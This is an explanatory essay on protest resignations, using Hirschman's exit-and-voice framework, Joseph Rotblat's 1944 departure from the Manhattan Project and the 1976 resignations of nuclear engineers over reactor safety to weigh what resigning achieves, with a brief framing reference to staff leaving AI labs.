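# Protest resignations by scientists, engineers and officials, and what they suggest for AI labs

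## What is a protest resignation, and what could it achieve?

In a protest resignation, someone leaves a post because they object to what the institution is doing, and tells the institution or the public why. Government officials, weapons scientists, engineers, auditors and lawyers have all resigned in protest. In 2026 the practice drew worldwide attention when staff resigned from frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people who resign in protest hope to change a decision. Others mainly want to stop taking part in it, which they can achieve by resigning even if the decision stands.

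In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Hall Hall (2021) describes a clear case of a protest resignation, her own. She was the British diplomat in Washington responsible for explaining Brexit to American audiences, and in December 2019 she sent the acting ambassador a resignation letter because she believed the government was asking her to tell half-truths. Definitions vary in how much explanation they require. In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, a study of the first Trump administration, Clark (2021) counted any resignation as a protest if there was some indication that it was motivated by disagreement with the administration.

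Quiet exits, whistleblowing and dismissals all resemble protest resignations. In a quiet exit, the person leaves over an objection but keeps the reason private. For example, an official who dislikes a policy might take early retirement and tell colleagues it was time to go. Whistleblowing means disclosing specific information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and it does not require leaving. The intelligence official whose complaint led to Donald Trump's first impeachment filed it with an inspector general while still in government. In a dismissal, the employer decides that the person will leave. Six members of a presidential advisory council on HIV/AIDS resigned in June 2017, and six months later Trump fired the rest.

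Refusal to join means turning down a post rather than leaving one. In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had helped build the first atomic bomb, called on scientists to stop all work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong*. A young physicist who turned down a weapons job after that appeal would be an example. Refusal to sign means staying in the post but withholding a required approval, such as an engineer's approval for a launch. Four federal prosecutors did something close to this in February 2020, when they withdrew from the case against Roger Stone, an ally of Trump, after their superiors overruled their sentencing recommendation. Clark notes that only one of them also left the government.

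### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most thinking about these choices goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which argued that people dissatisfied with an organisation have two basic responses, exit and voice. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* describes exit as leaving, which ends a person's part in what the group does and may also signal that something is wrong. It describes voice as staying and trying to persuade the other members or the leaders. Voice is often harder and more stressful than exit. It ranges from a remark in a meeting to a dissent channel, an official procedure through which staff can record disagreement and receive a reply.

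The two responses interfere with each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railways could do without their money because the state covered the losses, and managers no longer heard their complaints. The same can happen in a workplace. If two members of a ten-person safety team raise nearly all the objections and both resign, the next meeting will have fewer objections, and a manager may easily mistake this for agreement.

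Yet voice without the possibility of exit can be weak too. Hirschman pointed to the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War and had settled into an accepted role as official dissenters. Colleagues knew what they would say and could discount it in advance. A dissenter who might resign is harder to discount, because ignoring the objection could mean losing the person. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. A threat to leave also carries more weight when it comes from a loyal member.

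The option to leave is useful mostly before anyone uses it, but it is less clear how easy leaving should be. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reassessment of Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, and that they respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. A plausible reason is that in the middle case the people with the best outside offers go, and those who stay lose their most confident critics. Many workplaces that employ specialists are probably in this position.

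### Five possible effects

Most simply, a resignation can withdraw scarce labour. If few people can do the job, the work slows or gets worse. Staffing and scheduling records would show a post that stayed empty, a deadline that slipped because the person had left, or a concession that managers offered to keep them.

A resignation can also persuade people that a warning is sincere. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. Suppose a person loses C by leaving, and someone who did not believe the warning could gain at most B, in attention or reputation, by pretending to believe it. Leaving distinguishes sincere people from pretenders only if C is larger than B. This is why arguments about a resignation so often turn into arguments about what the person gave up. Hall Hall reports that critics tend to dismiss officials who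 resign as having stalled careers or political motives. She is candid about her own sacrifice, which was smaller because she had the right to live in the United States and a full career already behind her. In Clark's count, 87 of those who resigned from the Trump administration held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards, and 55 were full-time employees. For most of the 87, leaving can't have cost much income. Good evidence of this effect would be an audience that dismissed a person's warning, then changed its mind when that person resigned over it.

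Resigning may free a person to speak. Eric Rubin, a career American diplomat whom Hall Hall interviewed, holds that officials must resign before they criticise government policy in public. Some restrictions still apply after they leave. Britain's Official Secrets Act binds officials for life, and the letter confirming Hall Hall's departure reminded her of it. Lawyers who make a "noisy withdrawal" have even less freedom, since they can leave a client and disown earlier documents but cannot reveal confidences. To show that a resignation freed someone to speak, one would need to find something they disclosed afterwards that was not already public and that a serving colleague could not have said.

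A resignation may lead others to act. Colleagues may resign too, a legislator may open an inquiry, or a regulator may ask for documents. Timing alone is poor evidence that the resignation caused these actions. After Trump's remarks about the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in August 2017, the chief executive of the drug company Merck resigned from the president's manufacturing council, and eleven other members resigned within days. The first resignation may have influenced them, but all twelve had heard the same remarks, and many might have left anyway. Some of them explained that they had come to think a united withdrawal would have more impact, and such explanations are better evidence than the order of the resignations.

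The fifth effect is that the person who leaves stops taking part in the conduct. Showing this requires only that the person had a part and gave it up, even if the institution didn't change. Clark's cases differ in whether the person had such a part. The acting head of the American embassy in Beijing resigned in June 2017 because it was his job to deliver formal notice that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement. Elon Musk and Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, left presidential advisory councils over the same decision, but neither would have had any role in carrying it out. They were distancing themselves from a policy, and Clark thinks most of the resignations in her study were of this type.

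### The replacement effect

When someone resigns in protest, someone else usually takes over the work, which reduces the resignation's impact. This reduction is called the replacement effect, an idea familiar from writing on career choice. An example on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the post and saved, say, 95 of those patients, the first surgeon made a difference of five lives. Similarly, a resignation's effect on the work is the difference between what the person who left would have done and what the successor does.

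A successor may do more harm than the person who resigned would have done, or less. Hall Hall asked herself whether resigning merely lets "others with fewer scruples" move in. The experience of Erica Newland, a Justice Department lawyer whom Clark discusses, suggests that staying can also do harm. Newland stayed for a time to narrow Trump's executive orders and make them less destructive. She later concluded that careful drafting had made the restrictions on travel from several Muslim-majority countries harder for courts to block, and that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services altogether. If she was right, a less skilled lawyer in her place would have done less harm.

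80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had promoted the argument that workers are replaceable, warned against relying on it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The charity says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who wants to be confident that they are has to study the particular labour market in detail. Its simplest suggestion is to ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire you. An employee thinking of resigning could usefully find out what their employer would do without them.

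The argument is also about one person leaving alone. Kagan (2011) examines cases in which many people acting together cause a bad result although no single person's act seems to matter. Work on a large project can look like that to each member of staff. Suppose that a project with a team of 50 stops once some fixed number leave, and that the number of the other 49 who leave is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. Then one more departure has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping the project. This is a small chance of a large effect, and people who conclude that they make no difference have usually treated it as zero.

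Replacing someone who resigns mainly reduces the first of the five effects, because a successor can do that person's work but can't retract their public statements.

### What would have happened anyway

Rubin thinks that resignations rarely affect policy and that the typical resigner is a "One Day Wonder", in the news briefly and then gone. He cites the diplomats whose resignations over the invasion of Iraq did nothing to slow it. Two years after her own resignation, Hall Hall put herself in the same category. These are informed judgements, but it is hard to establish whether a resignation succeeded or failed, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

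It is equally hard to know what people achieve by staying. Matt Waxman advised the US Defense Department on detainees in 2004 and 2005, disagreed with the policy, and stayed to argue against it from inside. The policy did change. The executive branch revised its interrogation methods, Congress set minimum standards of treatment in 2005, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions applied. Because all three branches of government were already acting, it is very hard to say how much Waxman contributed by staying, or what his resignation would have added. The best available evidence in such cases is a record the decision-makers made at the time of what they intended before the objection and why they changed course.

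A second problem is that some cases are more likely to become known than others. Clark assembled her list from press compilations of departures and from searches of Google and Twitter, and knew of no comparable list for any earlier administration. This method finds people who left publicly, but misses quiet exits and threats to resign that worked so well that nobody had to leave. People are also more likely to remember resigners whom later events proved right or who became famous for other reasons. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and won a Nobel Peace Prize half a century later.

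Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 protest resignations change something. If people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that changed nothing, 8 of the 17 remembered cases are successes. The success rate would appear to be 47 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Threats to resign that succeeded without becoming public create an error in the opposite direction, and nobody knows how large it is.

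### Leaving when nothing changes

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought there was reason to leave an institution even if it would carry on exactly as before. She held that officials who obey an institution support it, whatever they privately think, and that people who stay to prevent something worse are usually deceiving themselves. On this view, people are responsible for what they contribute, even if someone else would have contributed it in their place.

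Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, opens with a scientist who uses that excuse when he takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He concedes that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. Course notes on the essay from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) warn that people who accept this form of argument can use it to rationalise almost any terrible behaviour. In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits empty every bowl.

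One objection to resigning on these grounds is that it puts personal integrity above results. MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, which counts against a resignation that makes none. When American commentators argued in 2016 about whether to serve under Trump, the national security lawyer Susan Hennessey wrote that staying home to satisfy ideals of personal integrity would not make the world safer. Many writers on political ethics go further and consider it irresponsible for anyone in high office to refuse to do wrong in a good cause, a position that *Seductions of Power* describes and questions. Scientists have made a milder version of the argument. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* quotes the botanist Arthur Galston, whose early research contributed to the herbicide Agent Orange, as concluding that a scientist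 worried about the consequences of his work should stay involved with it to the end.

In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2021) uses the cases of two lawyers who worked for the Nazi government to test Arendt's claim that staying is always support. Bernhard Lösener helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws and said afterwards that he had limited the harm by narrowing their definition of a Jew. Helmuth James von Moltke advised the military high command on international law and argued against war crimes, often alone. According to Clark's summary of Luban, Moltke once lost a vote on the persecution of Jews by 24 to 1 but still won over his superiors. The regime later executed him. His record is hard to reconcile with Arendt's claim. But an official who helped to write the laws, as Lösener did, can give a very similar justification for staying. Luban thinks much depends on whether the official has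 real room to resist, which requires allies or at least silent sympathisers.

The complicity argument for resigning is therefore strongest when the job consists of the objectionable act and there is no room left to resist. If the act is only one task among many, refusing that task may be enough. Luban wrote in 2016 that officials in an otherwise tolerable government must refuse to take part in a human rights violation but need not always resign over it. Hall Hall could not have stayed and refused for long, because her entire job was Brexit.

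## What did Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project change?

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, in December 1944. The project went on without him, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eight months later. Rotblat spent most of his remaining sixty years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The campaign was probably not a result of the resignation, since hardly anyone knew he had resigned over the bomb until he published an account in 1985, four decades into his campaigning.

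### Joining and leaving

Rotblat moved to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He already suspected that uranium could be used to make a bomb, but he did not know whether to pursue the idea. That August he went to Warsaw to collect his wife, Tola. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989 with the historian Martin Sherwin, he recalled asking his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice during the visit. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said that he would not do such work himself. Tola was too ill to travel, and Rotblat returned alone just before Germany invaded.

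The fall of Poland convinced Rotblat to work on an atomic bomb. He reasoned that German physicists might build one, and that only the ability to retaliate would stop Hitler from using it. According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he took the idea to Chadwick in November 1939, and their experiments in Liverpool contributed to the British report that helped persuade the Americans to go ahead. His resignation could not undo this early work, which may well have mattered more to the bomb than anything he did later.

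Members of the British team that left for America in 1943 needed British citizenship. Rotblat refused it because he planned to return to Poland after the war, but Chadwick persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to make an exception. Rotblat reached the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944.

In March Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging. Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets (*Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that the project was betraying an ally. His talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who expected a nuclear arms race between East and West, added to his unease.

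Rotblat had also begun to doubt that Germany could build a bomb. The American effort was enormous and still unfinished, so a country fighting for survival was unlikely to succeed sooner. He wasn't certain, and he kept working. Late in 1944, Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

Rotblat left about eight months after the dinner. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat in his last years, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that the remark had shocked Rotblat but that he left because of the news about Germany. This agrees with the 1985 article and explains the delay, since Rotblat left when his one reason for joining no longer held.

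Chadwick took the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat supposedly planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished article in which he wrote that they discussed literature and the war but never the project. He suspected that someone had overheard them and made up the rest.

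The dossier contained dates that Rotblat could disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to Bernstein, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Chadwick and the security staff knew that he had resigned in protest, but almost everyone else at Los Alamos would have thought he was going home to find his wife.

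### Did he resign, or did the British send him home?

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 article suggested, "but no less noble". Brown had earlier made the stronger claim that Chadwick pushed Rotblat out. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that he heard Brown argue this at a public event, around the time Brown's biography, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience*, was published in 2012.

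The argument depends on a dispute about French scientists. Groves had let several of them work for the project in Canada because the British insisted. After the Allies drove the Germans from France, the scientists wanted to visit Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist. Groves feared that they would pass on what they knew, and in December 1944 this became a row between the British and American governments. Chadwick could simplify his position by removing anyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Chadwick also had work for him in England. Brown quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return to Liverpool.

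Rotblat had warned readers that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements", though he did not consider them unimportant. The story about his wife, Tola, was a cover, but he was in fact worried about her. Her last letter from occupied Poland had reached him five years before he left the project.

The order of events counts against the idea that Chadwick simply removed Rotblat. Rotblat told Sherwin he was sure he had heard the news about Germany in October 1944, and that he decided to leave after that conversation. The Department of Energy puts it in November. On either date, he asked to leave before the French dispute came to a head, so the dispute could explain why Chadwick let him go but not why he asked. Rotblat also remembered that Chadwick was unhappy about the request and expected it to cause trouble with the Americans, whereas Chadwick would presumably have been relieved if he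 had wanted Rotblat gone.

All of this rests on what Rotblat remembered forty years later, and his memory was not always reliable. He told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves's appointment book places Rotblat in Washington on 25 February. The October date is also hard to explain, because the American mission investigating German bomb work found its direct evidence only towards the end of November. Rotblat answered that Chadwick saw intelligence before other people did. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) found papers in his archive that were inconsistent with parts of his account. For instance, Rotblat wrote that a box holding all his documents disappeared on the train to New York and never turned up, yet the archive holds many of his papers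 from Los Alamos.

Rotblat's accounts of what Groves said also differ. In the 1985 article, he has Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he did not vouch for the exact words. In the interview with Sherwin, he has Groves calling this one purpose of the project, which is much less startling. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". It is easier to believe because Groves testified under oath in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. Brown's biography also raises the possibility that Groves was testing Rotblat's loyalty.

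The cover story makes the question harder to settle. If a letter from December 1944 gave Tola as the reason for leaving, Rotblat might have been leaving for her sake or might only have agreed to say so. A dated note by Chadwick recording who first raised the departure would be better evidence. Without one, it seems most likely that Rotblat wanted to leave on principle but also had personal reasons, and that his superiors found it convenient to agree.

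### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, and he often wondered why they did not leave when that fear ended. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought debate about the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to take a stand once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers if they said so alone. Rotblat thought that all three groups, the "scientists with a social conscience", were a minority, and that most of the staff were content to let others decide how their work was used.

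Rotblat couldn't discuss the question with colleagues after he asked to leave, so the list comes from earlier conversations and from much later ones, when people had had time to improve their reasons. It is still useful evidence of how people postpone objections. Anyone who waited for the test on 16 July 1945 before joining the debate had three weeks until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), Rotblat attributes much of the project's momentum after Germany's defeat to inertia, because the scientists had come so far and wanted to finish.

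The Department of Energy states that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds during the war. Bernstein says only that he knows of no other. His version is safer, because Rotblat's own reason stayed out of public view for forty years, and anyone who left under similar conditions and never wrote about it would be missing from the record. The claim also covers only one of the project's many sites.

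Some physicists refused to join the wartime project at all. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography, names Max Born and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain how uranium atoms split. They were less complicit than Rotblat, who worked towards a bomb for about five years before he stopped, but they also had less inside knowledge to draw on afterwards. Rotblat had learned at Los Alamos that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, years before the public heard of it.

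### The effect on the project

Rotblat's resignation had no visible effect on the bomb. His main task had been to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission, one of a great many experiments. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded even the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. Losing one experimental physicist was unlikely to delay such a project, and nothing in Rotblat's account suggests that it did.

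Because of the cover story, nobody else had much chance to respond either. Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party, but he gave them no warning to consider or example to follow. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the United States would not let him back in until 1964 because of the spying accusation. But his exclusion could not show others how strongly he objected to the project, because almost nobody knew why he had left.

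Rotblat stopped taking part in nuclear weapons work, though less completely than the usual story implies. Wellerstein reports from Brown's talk that for some years after the war, Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. He moved to a medical college only in 1950.

### Where the later campaign came from

Brown dates Rotblat's activism to August 1945. Rotblat had recently learned that Tola was dead, and the news of the bombings deepened his despair. He decided to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics, where his knowledge would do good directly.

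Rotblat first campaigned through the Atomic Scientists Association, which he helped set up in Britain in 1946. It called for international control of nuclear energy, and he organised its Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the technology's uses and dangers. The association lost its influence after Britain decided to build its own bomb. Rotblat was by then an outsider to weapons work, but the association's most prominent members still had ties to it. Its vice-presidents, several of them close to the government, blocked antinuclear statements, and the association dissolved in 1959.

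He had more success with an analysis of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. A Japanese scientist who had studied the dust later described its composition to Rotblat, who worked out that the bomb had three stages. A fission explosion set off fusion, and the fusion set off more fission, which produced far more fallout than the American authorities had admitted. He published despite official opposition, which a scientist still working on weapons could hardly have done. But by then, ten years after he left, Chadwick and other members of the wartime team had also returned to universities. Brown notes that the analysis used no inside knowledge.

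The philosopher Bertrand Russell met Rotblat through a BBC programme about the Bikini test. In July 1955 Russell launched a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed just before his death, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs could end humanity. Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference in case reporters asked technical questions, because Rotblat was the only one of the eleven signatories who had worked on the Manhattan Project. His departure from the project added nothing to his standing with the reporters, who didn't know about it.

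The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them, from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash Conferences became a series of private meetings where Western and Soviet scientists could discuss arms control without representing their governments. Rotblat ran the organisation until 1973, but in Physics Today he credited Russell with starting it. Rotblat had drawn up the agenda for the first meeting with Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project in Chicago and had not resigned. Bernard Feld, who followed Rotblat as secretary-general, had also worked on the bomb during the war. The best evidence that Pugwash did not depend on Rotblat's resignation is that people who stayed on the project could do much the same work afterwards.

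How much Pugwash achieved is uncertain. Many people credit it with preparing the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, though the governments that negotiated the treaty had their own reasons. At an event described in British Pugwash's *The launch of Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), the peace researcher Paul Rogers told a friendly audience that Pugwash had reached people around Mikhail Gorbachev and helped persuade him that the Soviet Union could not sustain the arms race. Times Higher Education's review, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), also credits Rotblat with influencing governments, but notes that Pugwash was sometimes poorly led.

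For most of these years the resignation played no public part. Rotblat didn't want to talk about it, and he wrote the 1985 article only because editors at the Bulletin pressed him. Greg Mitchell, who then edited the antinuclear magazine Nuclear Times, recalls in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* that he had never heard of Rotblat before the article appeared. The story may have added to Rotblat's standing in the ten years before the Nobel Prize, but the committee honoured him and Pugwash for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms.

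In his own account, Rotblat traced his change of career to working on the bomb, which had taught him how quickly pure research finds a use. He would have learned that even if he had stayed until August 1945. Leaving may still have had some effect, because he may have told friends in Britain about it privately, and the experience may have made him more determined.

### The scientists who objected from inside

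Six months after Rotblat sailed, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried directly to influence the decision on whether to use the bomb. The younger ones had been holding seminars on its consequences, even though the Army, according to CERN Courier, had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. A committee under the physicist James Franck then produced the Franck Report, which Rabinowitch largely wrote. The report urged the government not to use the bomb against civilians without warning, proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place, and called for international control of nuclear energy.

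The committee submitted it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, in June 1945. Within days, a panel of four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, next organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July and signed by seventy people, asked him not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published their surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard agreed to send it through official channels, and Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman almost certainly never saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for a way to act against Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask about a 1943 meeting, hoping to learn that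 Szilard had revealed secrets and could be charged under the Espionage Act.

Neither Rotblat nor the Chicago scientists managed to prevent the bombing. But the Chicago scientists gave reasons and proposed an alternative, and their objections reached at least some of the officials involved before the decision and obliged the senior scientists to answer. Rotblat's objection reached Chadwick and a security officer. The Chicago scientists also had colleagues who shared their concerns, and after the war many of them joined groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which helped to develop and promote an American proposal for international control. The United Nations could not agree on a plan, and the arms race began. Rabinowitch edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from its founding in December 1945 until his death in 1973. In 1985 his successors at the Bulletin persuaded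 Rotblat to explain why he had left the Manhattan Project.

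## What happened when nuclear and defence experts resigned and published their reasons?

Security officials had kept Joseph Rotblat from telling his colleagues why he was leaving. Four nuclear engineers resigned in early 1976, and a computer scientist left a missile-defence panel in 1985. All five made their technical arguments public almost at once, so other experts could check them and the institutions had to answer them.

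### Robert Pollard and Indian Point

Robert Pollard coordinated the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. On 13 January 1976 he handed his supervisor a letter of resignation. According to the commission's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976), the chairman learned of this minutes later from a CBS reporter during a filmed interview.

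Pollard's *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) described specific defects. The commission's rules listed four acceptable valve arrangements for certain pipes that pass through the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. All four used valves that were locked shut or closed automatically. Many pipes at Indian Point 3 had none of these arrangements, and operators would have had to close some valves by hand. When Pollard asked the commission's containment specialists about this, they told him that they knew, that other licensed plants were the same, and that it was too late to require changes.

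He also warned that water collecting in the containment after an accident could flood the motors of valves needed to control the accident, and that a pump spinning too fast could throw off heavy pieces of its flywheel. He claimed that the cables of main and backup safety systems ran too close together. Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 occasions. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if a fire in a shared cable tunnel disables both once in 10,000 occasions, losing both becomes about a hundred times more likely.

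The chairman of Consolidated Edison, which built the plants, replied that Indian Point had run for twelve years without harming the public, according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. That record was weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because a plant with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year would still have an 89 per cent chance of avoiding one for twelve years.

The regulator's main reply was that Pollard's points were "not new". In a letter to a congressman on 31 March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) added that a special task group had re-examined each point and found that staff had considered it adequately. But Pollard had never said the problems were new. His complaint was that the staff knew about such problems and approved the plants anyway. He had quoted the commission's own files, including a record that outside advisers were "appalled" by the electrical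 layout of Indian Point 2 in 1970. He thought a regulator should let a plant run only when there was a sound technical case that it was safe, rather than require critics to prove that it must shut down.

### The General Electric engineers

On 2 February, three weeks after Pollard resigned, three managers left General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Dale Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group reviewing containments, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Gregory Minor had worked on safety and control systems. They called in the press and announced they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power.

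Their objections went well beyond engineering. Minor (1976) told his manager that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet, and he wrote about radioactive waste, plutonium and terrorism. Giving up well-paid jobs showed that the three men believed what they said, but not that they were right. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, nobody doubted their sincerity, but some scientists suspected that politics had determined the timing. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its discussions might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards.

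General Electric said the engineers who resigned had never mentioned "any broad concern" to management. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by an antinuclear group he worked with, describes his failed attempts to get the company, the regulator and the plants' operators to deal with containment safety. Both accounts could be true, since a manager can press for one repair without telling his employer that he has doubts about the whole industry.

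The engineers' technical case came out in congressional hearings, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened on 18 February. All four engineers testified, and the printed record runs to 1,797 pages. The day before the hearings opened, the regulator had asked its standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whether the engineers had raised anything new to the panel or anything that called for action.

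One of the three engineers' claims was about the nozzles that spray water over the fuel if a reactor loses its coolant. They testified that General Electric had measured the spray pattern only in cold tests, and that European experiments suggested rising steam could keep the water from the fuel. The company answered on 25 March, at a meeting transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Working Group No. 4* (1976). Pat Marriott, who managed General Electric's work on emergency cooling, agreed that the company measured the pattern in air, with fans to imitate the steam. He also said that after learning of Swedish tests in 1974, the company had tried its own nozzles in steam, and that the spray from some narrowed noticeably.

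Marriott denied that this made the reactors unsafe. Many nozzles overlapped above each bundle of fuel, every reactor had two spray systems, and in nearly all of them water rising from below would cool the core even if the spray did nothing. Rising steam delayed the water but did not stop it. General Electric largely accepted what the engineers had said about the tests but disputed how much it mattered. Another of its managers told the meeting that critics had "not come up with a single new issue", although the chairman had just introduced core spray as a new topic for the advisory committee.

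### What happened to the Mark I containment

Bridenbaugh's best-known claim was that a broken pipe could tear apart the Mark I, the containment around General Electric's early reactors, because nobody had designed it for the forces involved. If a pipe breaks inside a Mark I, steam rushes from the chamber around the reactor into a doughnut-shaped tank of water, which condenses the steam and keeps the pressure down. The designers relied on tests from 1958 to 1962, but tests of a later model between 1972 and 1974 showed that air driven ahead of the steam would throw a slug of water against the structures above.

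The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that the original design had left these forces out. But its *Safety Evaluation Report* (1980) also says that it wrote to every owner of a Mark I in February and April 1975, about a year before Bridenbaugh resigned, asking them to calculate the forces. The dispute was over what to do in the meantime. Bridenbaugh told Reuters in 2011, in an interview carried by Today, that he thought some plants should have shut down until the analysis was finished.

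The regulator let the plants keep running. In December 1977 its staff concluded that the containments could withstand the most probable forces, and it exempted operating plants from the usual structural safety factor for about two years while the work continued. In July 1980 it published criteria for permanent modifications, meant to restore the safety margin the designers had intended. Owners strengthened the steel and fitted devices to soften the discharge of steam into the pool.

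The resignations may have added pressure to finish this work, but they did not start it. Bridenbaugh was also not the first insider to doubt this type of containment. The antinuclear group NIRS has published a memo from September 1972 in which Stephen Hanauer, a government safety official, recommended that the United States stop licensing it. His superior, Joseph Hendrie, largely agreed but rejected the idea because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power".

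In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Reporters went back to Bridenbaugh, but some of the coverage changed his argument. NBC Bay Area told viewers that the three had resigned because the reactor might be unstable in an earthquake. In ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011), Bridenbaugh said he believed that the flaws he had identified had been corrected at Fukushima, though the Mark I was still "a little more susceptible" than other designs to an accident that breached it. He told Reuters that the disaster was not a direct result of the containment. His 1976 warning was about the sudden forces after a pipe break, whereas the Fukushima reactors lost cooling for days and melted down. The accident is therefore poor evidence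 that he had been right, although it showed the dangers of a containment with little margin.

### Proposition 15

The three had resigned to support a measure that would have set conditions on nuclear power. After one year, according to the official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, it would have banned new plants and limited existing ones to 60 per cent of their licensed power unless accident victims were assured full compensation. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut output by 10 per cent a year unless two thirds of the legislature confirmed that safety and waste systems worked. Opponents called the measure a disguised ban.

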